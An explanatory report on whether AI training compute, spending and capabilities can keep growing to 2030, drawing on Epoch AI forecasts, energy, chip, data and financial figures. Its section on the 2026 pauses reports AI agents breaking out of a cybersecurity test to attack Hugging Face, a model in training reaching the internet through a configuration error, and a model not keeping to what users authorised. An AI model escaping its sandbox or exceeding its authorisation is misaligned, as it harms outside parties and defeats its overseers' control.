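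### The 2024 forecast

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, exceeding GPT-4's compute by the same factor that GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. The study found that such a run would likely be feasible and projected that electricity would run short first, followed by chips.

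The forecast has held up so far. Training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Fourfold yearly growth from there gives 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. In its newer work, including *AI in 2030* from September 2025 and the 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI still expects the trends to continue to 2030.

The most recent part of the trend is the hardest to check, because AI companies rarely publish the size of their training runs. If annual growth had dropped from fivefold to 2.5-fold after Grok 4, the leading run in November 2026 would be only about 2.5 times smaller than on the old trend. An outside estimate of an undisclosed run could easily be wrong by that much.

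### Why fivefold growth can't last

The compute of a training run depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they are and how long it lasts. Its growth therefore has three sources:

5 ≈ 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.4

The first factor is growth in the computing power of AI chips sold, and the second is growth in the length of runs. The third is the remainder, which has to come from the leading runs using a growing share of the world's chips.

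Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since better methods would appear before they finished. On the current trend, leading runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If training runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

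The leading AI companies' share of the world's chips can't grow forever either. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Even OpenAI's computing power would therefore grow about 4.5-fold a year, against 2.5-fold for the market. If the three companies together kept up that pace, they would need every AI chip in the world within two to three years of 2025. Since they can't get every chip, their growth has to slow before then. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they hold a much larger share.

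The slowdown would matter less for 2030 than one might expect. The table shows when a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would arrive, projecting forward from Grok 4.

| Growth after July 2025 | Run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations |
|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | Early 2029 |
| 4-fold a year | Late 2029 |
| 5-fold until the end of 2027, then 2.5-fold | Early 2030 |
| 2.5-fold a year | Early 2032 |

Even in the last row, compute doubles every nine months. That is a large slowdown, but not a stall.

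### Chips and memory

A specialised factory joins an AI chip's processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single package. In 2024 packaging and memory were scarcer than processors. Epoch AI calculated that two million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the expected output for that year, would take only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the chips' manufacturer. Packaging capacity, by contrast, had to more than double during 2024, from about 14,000 wafers a month to more than 33,000.

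The 2024 study projected that the number of chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold has since grown 2.5-fold a year. If each chip became about 1.4 times faster a year, the number of chips grew by about 80% a year, near the top of the range. Chipmakers have so far relieved the packaging bottleneck about as fast as the optimistic forecasts assumed.

Memory production may be harder to expand. Much of the 2024 growth in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came from converting factory lines that had been making ordinary memory, and each line can be converted only once. SK Hynix, the leading HBM supplier, expected demand to grow by 60% a year, and in October 2025 it said it had already sold all its memory output for 2026. A new memory factory takes years to build and equip, so supply in 2028 depends largely on decisions companies have already made.

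Growth in chip sales has slowed before, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Chip performance per dollar also rises in bursts. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation, so little could be inferred about the trend from a few weak quarters.

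### How efficient can a chip become?

The closest thing to a hard limit is the energy each operation needs. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, divide it into two parts, the energy to switch transistors and the energy to charge the wires between them:

E = Q · N_T + C · L · N · V²

Q is the heat from one transistor switch and N_T is the number of switches per operation. In the second part, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per operation and V the voltage.

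Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit at room temperature. A transistor needs at least ten times as much to hold its state reliably. Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum efficiency by sampling from a plausible range for each quantity in the calculation. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for precision, that is about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022.

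The computing power that leading AI supercomputers get from each watt has grown 1.34-fold a year, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of about 500 systems. At that rate chips reach the bound after

ln 207 / ln 1.34 ≈ 18 years

or around 2040. The estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of five, which moves the date by about five and a half years, so the bound is unlikely to matter before 2030.

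Progress may still slow before chips reach their theoretical bound, as it did for steam plants, which stalled far below theirs. The capacitance of a metre of on-chip wire hasn't fallen meaningfully since 2007. The industry's 2022 roadmap projects that the spacing between transistors will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and that the voltage will fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion to the spacing, the energy needed to charge one would fall by a factor of only 1.7. Any further improvement would have to come from charging fewer wires per operation, by using simpler circuits or less precise numbers.

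The roadmap's record is a reason for caution, though. In the early 2000s it projected that leakage would dominate processor power by the end of that decade. Chipmakers then adopted transistor shapes that leak far less, and a 2014 study put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy use. Ho and colleagues also exclude some designs that could exceed their bound, such as reversible computing, which would recover part of the energy instead of turning it all into heat.

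### Electricity

Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the ten leading AI supercomputers roughly doubled each year from 2019 to 2025. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. They projected that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and said power would likely be the main constraint.

The trend has continued. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the largest operating site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 MW. If its power doubles every year, it passes 10 GW after

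t = ln(10 / 0.946) / ln 2 ≈ 3.4 years

or early in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which would bring the date forward to mid-2029. These figures may cover only the computing equipment. Cooling and power conversion add roughly 20%, according to the 2024 study, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* tracks this larger total. Counting them would bring 10 GW about three months closer.

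According to the 2024 study, single sites of 1 to 5 GW were likely to be possible by 2030. At the present pace, the largest site will pass 5 GW between late 2028 and early 2029, so either that range is too low or growth in the size of single sites will slow before 2030.

Ten gigawatts is only about 2% of average US electricity production, so the obstacle is connecting and delivering power rather than a shortage of energy. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but a new power plant waits about five years on average for a connection to the American grid. Transmission lines take about ten years and transformers up to two.

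Data-centre companies can save years of waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power, and they can afford to. Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas plants for a training run would add about 20% to the cost of the chips in 2024, and about 40% by 2030. xAI ran Colossus partly on mobile gas turbines while it waited for the grid. But turbine makers now have long backlogs too, so some companies wait for turbines instead. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users to be able to cut their demand in an emergency, which may make it easier to connect them to the grid.

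### One site or many?

The power of the largest site is only one part of the power available for training, because a training run can use several sites at once, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. The 2024 study estimated that one company could gather 2 to 45 GW across the United States by 2030, with a central estimate of about 8 GW.

The speed of light limits the size of a training run spread across distant data centres, but that limit is remote. During training, the chips process a large batch of text and then share their results before starting the next one. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting the country's main data centres. Sharing results takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run could share results about 240 million times. With 60 million tokens (word fragments) in each batch, that would be enough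 for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ operations, 300 times the run expected in 2030.

The power that all AI chips need together is a stronger argument for a slowdown. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips required over 10 GW. If their computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency 1.34- to 1.43-fold, their power needs grow 1.75- to 1.9-fold, reaching about 160 to 230 GW by the end of 2030. (The higher efficiency figure follows from single sites, whose record computing power has doubled every seven months and power every ten.)

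The world would have to add 70 to 105 GW of power supply for AI in 2030 alone. The United States has three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance in the data of Pilz and colleagues. If it took the same share of the new supply, it would need to add 50 to 80 GW that year. During its large expansion of gas power between 2000 and 2010, it added an average of 25 GW a year.

The International Energy Agency's projection implies slower growth than the trend above. In April 2025 the agency estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030, an average of 108 GW. On the trend above, AI chips running at half load would use roughly that much, leaving nothing for other computing. The trend and the projection can't both be right unless chips' efficiency improves faster or they sit idle more often.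 The agency wrongly projected for years that solar growth would level off, so data centres may use more electricity than it projects.

### Will AI run out of text?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) warned in *Will we run out of data?* that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. Their 2024 revision moved the likely date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or about a year earlier if developers train models on more text than is efficient.

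The searchable web holds an estimated 510 trillion tokens. Only 10% to 40% are good enough to train on, but a model can learn from the same text several times, so the useful stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion. The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4 times larger each year.

Compute determines how much text a developer wants. A training run is most efficient when a model sees about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, and processing a token takes about six operations per parameter. A run on D tokens therefore takes

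C = 6 · D · (D / 20) = 0.3 · D²

operations. With 400 trillion tokens this is about 5 × 10²⁸, a quarter of the run that the 2024 study expected for 2030. Because demand grows so quickly, the forecast date is not very sensitive to the size of the stock. The estimate for the web runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens, but even a tenfold error moves the date by only 2.6 years.

The first deadline has passed without a stall, partly because developers learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to match curated collections. Training sets kept growing, from 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in 2024 to about 40 trillion for a Llama 4 model in 2025, though the second figure includes images as well as text. If they grow 2.4-fold a year from there, they would use up the 400 trillion tokens in late 2027, so the revised forecast has not failed yet.

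Developers have also found a partial replacement for text from the web. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic check, such as running the code or comparing a mathematical answer, rewards the attempts that succeed. The model learns from text it produced itself, so the supply of training text grows with computing power instead of with the web. OpenAI released its first model trained this way to reason at length in September 2024, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a similar method in January 2025. xAI says it used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for the model's initial training on text.

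Villalobos and colleagues called generated data one of the most promising ways around the limit on data, but warned that it works best where a computer can verify the result. Models that learn repeatedly from their own unchecked writing tend to become repetitive and less realistic. The scarce input may then be tasks with checkable answers, which are common in mathematics and programming but rare in legal advice and novel-writing. Paying people to write the missing text would be too expensive. Ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

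### Will growth slow before 2030?

A good case for a slowdown is that longer training runs and a growing share of the world's chips both look likely to stop adding to growth in training compute around 2027 or 2028. Training compute would then grow only as fast as chip production, and growth in chip production has already slowed once. Sustaining even 2.5-fold growth would require a record expansion of electricity supply by 2030, along with new memory factories. Epoch AI estimates that annual capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion.

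However, companies have repeatedly cleared these queues faster than cautious forecasters expected. The power of the largest site has grown faster since mid-2024 than it did before. Pilz and colleagues found that, from 2019 to 2025, the largest company supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. With that much room, training runs could grow fivefold a year for about 17 months even if the largest sites stopped growing. Using chips more efficiently can also free more of them for training. *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

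On this evidence, training compute will probably grow more slowly by about 2028, perhaps by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year. A stall before 2030 would require chip production and power supply to stop growing at nearly the same time, and none of the limits discussed here would cause that by then.

Construction gives some advance notice because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. A data center that will set a record for computing power in late 2028 should already be visible in permits and satellite images in late 2026. In a list from June 2026, Epoch AI expected no new record between Colossus 2 in July 2026 and a Google site called Goodnight in October 2027. Goodnight would have the computing power of 2 million H100 chips, when the trend implies almost 4 million. Meta's Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028, compared with about 5 million on the trend.

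The list's figure of 1.1 million for Colossus 2 has already proved too low. By November the estimate was 1.5 million, slightly above the trend.

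## Could money, buyers, rules or market structure stop the growth of AI?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. After reporting first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more, according to a Financial Times count cited in Tom's Hardware (2026). Most of the money goes to data centres and chips for AI, though Amazon's total also includes warehouses.

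*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the four companies' forecasts of their 2026 capital spending, which totaled more than $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. The small drop in October came from Microsoft, whose outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so the October forecasts imply $205–225 billion for the last quarter. That is close to the $210 billion they spent in the third quarter, which was 22% more than in the second, so quarterly growth may be about to pause.

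American output was about $30.5 trillion in 2025, by the investor Tunguz's figure, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts its recent growth at 6.2% a year before inflation. If output grows 6% a year and capital spending 77%, spending reaches 5% of output after

ln(5 / 1.34) / ln(1.77 / 1.06) ≈ 2.6 years

counting from 2025, when it was 1.34%. The last two columns of the table instead use the consensus forecast for 2027, $1.04 trillion, and assume that spending keeps growing at the same 43% afterwards.

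| Year | Spending at 77% growth | Share of US output | Spending on the consensus path | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $725 billion | 2.2% | $725 billion | 2.2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 3.7% | $1.04 trillion | 3.0% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6.3% | $1.5 trillion | 4.1% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 10.4% | $2.1 trillion | 5.6% |

Spending would therefore pass 5% of American output in 2028 or 2029. Growth of 77% a year can't last into the 2030s, because spending would exceed all American output by 2034.

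Forecasters already expect growth in AI spending to slow. 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) gives a consensus forecast, from the investment bank Jefferies, of $1.04 trillion in capital spending by four large technology companies in 2027. It also reports that Jefferies strategist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's expects six American companies to spend over $1 trillion in 2027, up from about $800 billion. TrendForce, a market research firm, is more optimistic. It expects spending by nine American and Chinese companies to grow 60% in 2027, after growing 106% in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

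Analysts' longer-term forecasts show spending close to a stall. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing*, reports that analysts expect the largest cloud companies' spending to stay at about 3% of output from 2027 to 2029, which means it would grow only as fast as the economy. This forecast resembles the solar projections that wrongly levelled off at the current rate year after year, so it is weak evidence that spending will level off.

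### Railways and telecoms

| Boom | Share of US output | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 6% at the peak in 1870, about 2.5% on average in the 1870s and 1880s | A financial panic in 1873; construction of new track fell by roughly three-quarters by 1875 |
| Telecoms | 1.2% at the peak in 2000 | Spending collapsed and a mild recession began in 2001 |
| AI, four companies | 2.2% in 2026 | |

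The railway average comes from Fortune (2026), and the 1870 peak from a 1960 book that Tunguz cites. The two crashes began at very different shares of output, so they give no usable ceiling for AI spending. AI spending passed the telecoms peak in 2025 and kept growing. Advisor Perspectives (2025) adds that the 1990s boom extended well beyond telecoms, because other companies were also buying computers and software.

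In both booms, use of the technology kept growing after the surge in spending ended. The American railway network grew from 70,000 miles in 1872 to over 160,000 in 1890. Telephone companies were using less than 3% of their fibre-optic lines in 2002, but internet traffic kept growing quickly and the idle fibre later carried some of it. AI equipment would lose its value sooner. According to Fitzgerald, about 65% of Google's technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and network equipment, which the company expects to use for about six years.

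Semafor pointed out in 2025 that railway and telecoms builders had relied on borrowed money, and that their lenders failed with them. The four technology companies were then paying for AI mostly out of their own profits. But their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in.

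PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle, a software company that now builds data centres for OpenAI, and finds that the five companies spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated in their latest quarter. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports Moody's estimate that the five also had $2.8 trillion of future commitments in mid-2026, most of which are not included in their debt figures. Moody's analysts think that most of these companies can borrow more but that rising financing costs could eventually slow their spending.

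Dependence on outside money, the warning sign from the earlier booms, is therefore present and growing. Investors have noticed. The gap between interest rates on corporate and government bonds has widened, and in Bank of America's November survey 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. Oracle expects its own capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

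Investors' worries have proved a false alarm before. Meta's share price fell by about three-quarters between late 2021 and late 2022, partly because of its spending plans. The company cut capital spending by 12% in 2023, and the four companies' total was roughly flat that year. That total then almost tripled by 2025.

### Does the revenue justify the spending?

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published an early warning in September 2023 titled *AI's $200B Question*. To estimate the revenue that a year's worth of Nvidia chips has to bring in over the chips' lifetime, he took the year's sales, doubled them to cover the rest of the data centre, and doubled them again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin.

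Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), or about $430 billion a year. By Cahn's method, a year's chips now need to earn $1.7 trillion. That is probably too high, because the method assumes that chips are half of a data centre's cost, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) estimates that chips and other equipment make up about 80%. With that share, a year's chips need to earn about $1.1 trillion, or $180 billion a year for six years.

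The two largest independent AI companies earn less than that between them.

| Company and period | Revenue | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts in its share prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Prospectus; interim figures are normally unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | The same |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion a year | Annualised; stated by its finance chief, unaudited |
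| OpenAI, September 2026 | About $70 billion a year | Annualised; unnamed sources in Axios, unconfirmed |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion a year, so the two companies together earn perhaps $140 billion a year, and half of that is unconfirmed. The comparison leaves out what Google, Meta and others earn from AI in their own products. It also leaves out the cost of chips bought in earlier years, which income from AI has to cover too.

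Growth is faster than in any of the earlier cases. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year before, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that the company's spending on computing fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). But quarterly growth has already slowed. Revenue grew 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and about 1.5-fold between the second and third, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

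A slowdown matters more to Anthropic than to most companies because it has committed to spending so much on computing. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts, and Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $44 billion a year, about two-thirds of its current annual revenue. The payments probably start lower and rise, so Anthropic can afford them only if its revenue keeps growing for several more years.

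Some of the money also goes from cloud companies to AI developers and back again. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, while Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon and about $114.5 billion from Google. Fast growth at the cloud companies is therefore weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), and part of that came from AI developers spending investors' money.

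Cahn's warning is three years old, and neither spending nor revenue had stalled by the end of November 2026. The gap he described remains, but we can't tell from it when a stall would come.

### Have buyers had enough?

If buyers were satisfied with the AI they have, most would move to cheaper models, as desktop makers moved to 3.5-inch disk drives. They could easily do so, because AI as good as that of 2023 now sells for a tiny fraction of its old price. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold.

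Businesses have been spending more on AI. For every $100 that customers spent with Anthropic a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, counting those who left. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in 2025 that 45% of Anthropic's users had moved to the new Claude 4 Sonnet within a month of its release. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026, and 73% expected to raise their AI budget while none planned to cut it.

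Ordinary users' demand for stronger models is harder to judge. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. The rise followed the release of GPT-5, which automatically selects whether to reason at length, so it doesn't only reflect users' choices. Most users may have been content with the weaker models or unaware that stronger ones existed.

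The businesses that pay most therefore haven't reached the performance overshoot that ended the race for camera pixels, and it's unclear whether consumers have. Businesses might also stop buying AI because it doesn't pay. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Buyers can't keep expanding their use indefinitely without seeing results.

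AI use is also spreading slowly. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months in the Census Bureau's survey, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, six points a year, it would take almost five years to reach half of all firms. This leaves plenty of future customers, but it also means most of the fast revenue growth has to come from existing customers spending more.

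### The 2026 pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the highest cyber risk threshold in its safety rules. OpenAI cited both as signs of growing risk in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety.

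| Date in 2026 | Company | What it halted | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Some weeks |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks, and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training tasks |
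| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI paused training in September after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed after it had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but 20 September fits the 11-day pause. Reuters (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised. Anthropic also disclosed in its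 prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

These pauses were too short to show up in a yearly trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an 11-day delay leaves the leading run about 5% smaller than it would have been, and outside estimates are too imprecise to detect a difference that small. Spending did not slow either. Both of OpenAI's pauses fell in the third quarter, when the four companies' spending set a record, and Nvidia expects sales of $130 billion in its next quarter.

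A pause by one company also leaves its rivals free to continue. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause when it lacks both adequate safeguards and a significant lead. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide agreement on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. He hoped a slowdown would gain "an extra year or two", as quoted in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Altman agreed and promised to bring in outside evaluators too. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

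Anthropic and OpenAI could each take the first step alone, but only the other two steps would slow the trend as a whole, and there is little sign of progress on them. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise may be sincere, but Anthropic has to pay for most of its reserved computing even if it doesn't use it, so a long pause would be very expensive.

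### Laws in force

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the model's developer to assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (2026). California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and a similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. The accord that Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September is voluntary.

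None of these rules limits the size of a training run or requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before selling it. They mostly require documents and reports, which cost little compared with a training run. By contrast, the American drug amendments of 1962 required approval before sale, and by one estimate they doubled the cost of a new drug.

Strict rules often follow a shocking accident, and the attack on Hugging Face may be one. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Congress acted within months of the drug disasters of 1937 and 1962, but it had not passed a comparable AI law by the end of November, more than four months after the attack. The warning sign is present, but we can't predict from it when strict rules would come. Local rules may matter sooner. Key4biz interprets the November elections in the United States as a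 call for stricter regulation of data centres, which could slow construction where electricity is already scarce.

### Few suppliers, many rivals

ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones that AI companies buy. The test from the telephone industry is whether a newcomer can reach customers without the dominant firm's permission. Lithography looks worst on this test because no newcomer is close to selling a rival machine. Nvidia faces more competition, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and Google has begun to sell complete systems to others.

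Competition among model developers does not appear weak. Epoch AI has recorded frequent changes of lead. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index on 7 September 2026, and by the end of the month a new Anthropic model led by several points. Xiaomi and other Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download, so a newcomer can reach customers without anyone's permission, though it still needs chips.

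AI's suppliers are concentrated, but they have been throughout the fast growth since 2020, so we can't use concentration to predict when growth would stop. The same was true of telephones and rocket launch. AI companies also replace their chips every few years, so Nvidia has to outdo its own earlier chips, like Intel in the model without AMD.

Buyers are concentrated too. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion (56%) of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales. One of them could cut back without stopping the trend. If Amazon, the biggest spender, held its 2027 spending at this year's $220 billion while the other three grew as fast as the consensus implies, the total would still rise by about 30%. A stall would require several of them to cut back at once, which is possible because the same investors and lenders judge all four.

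## Would a stall in inputs stall AI capabilities?

Training compute will probably grow more slowly by about 2028, but it is only one of the inputs that determine what an AI model can do. A model can also improve because researchers find better ways to train it, or because it uses more computing power for each answer.

### What more compute buys

Language models start with pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token of existing text. As compute grows, the average prediction error falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted

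error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The table assumes the efficient ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Training compute, operations | Error | Error above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.15 | 0.46 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.92 | 0.23 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 0.11 |
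| 10²⁸ | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the error that training can remove, so each increase reduces the error by half as much as the one before. A hundredfold increase takes about three years if compute grows fivefold a year, and five years if it grows 2.5-fold. The last two rows extend the formula well beyond the range of models it is based on.

Prediction error is only loosely related to what a model can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured the effect of compute on time horizons more directly. They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. A 1% increase in compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%, so doubling the horizon took

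2^(1/0.454) ≈ 4.6

times as much compute with the same training methods. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, while training compute grew only about 2.6-fold in the same time. On these figures, compute supplied a little over half of the growth in horizons, and better algorithms supplied the rest.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year for small pre-training runs to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. A commonly used estimate for pre-training is threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

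The range is so wide partly because most estimates come from taking the growth in capabilities, subtracting what compute explains and attributing the rest to algorithms. Any error in outside estimates of compute therefore becomes an error in the figure for algorithms. A more direct measure is the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

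Algorithms may also need growing compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found faster algorithmic progress in large training runs (2.5-fold a year) than in small ones (1.5-fold). They illustrate an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up, so a stall in compute would eventually stall capabilities. However, researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because their runs kept getting larger. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

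### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on the compute available for experiments. Both sources of growth in time horizons then depend on compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons. When they include human researchers, whose numbers might keep growing, the reduction is about 45% instead of 50%. If compute stopped growing, horizons would eventually stop growing too.

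Growth is expected to slow from fivefold a year to between 2.5- and 3.5-fold by 2028, which would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to between nine and twelve months.

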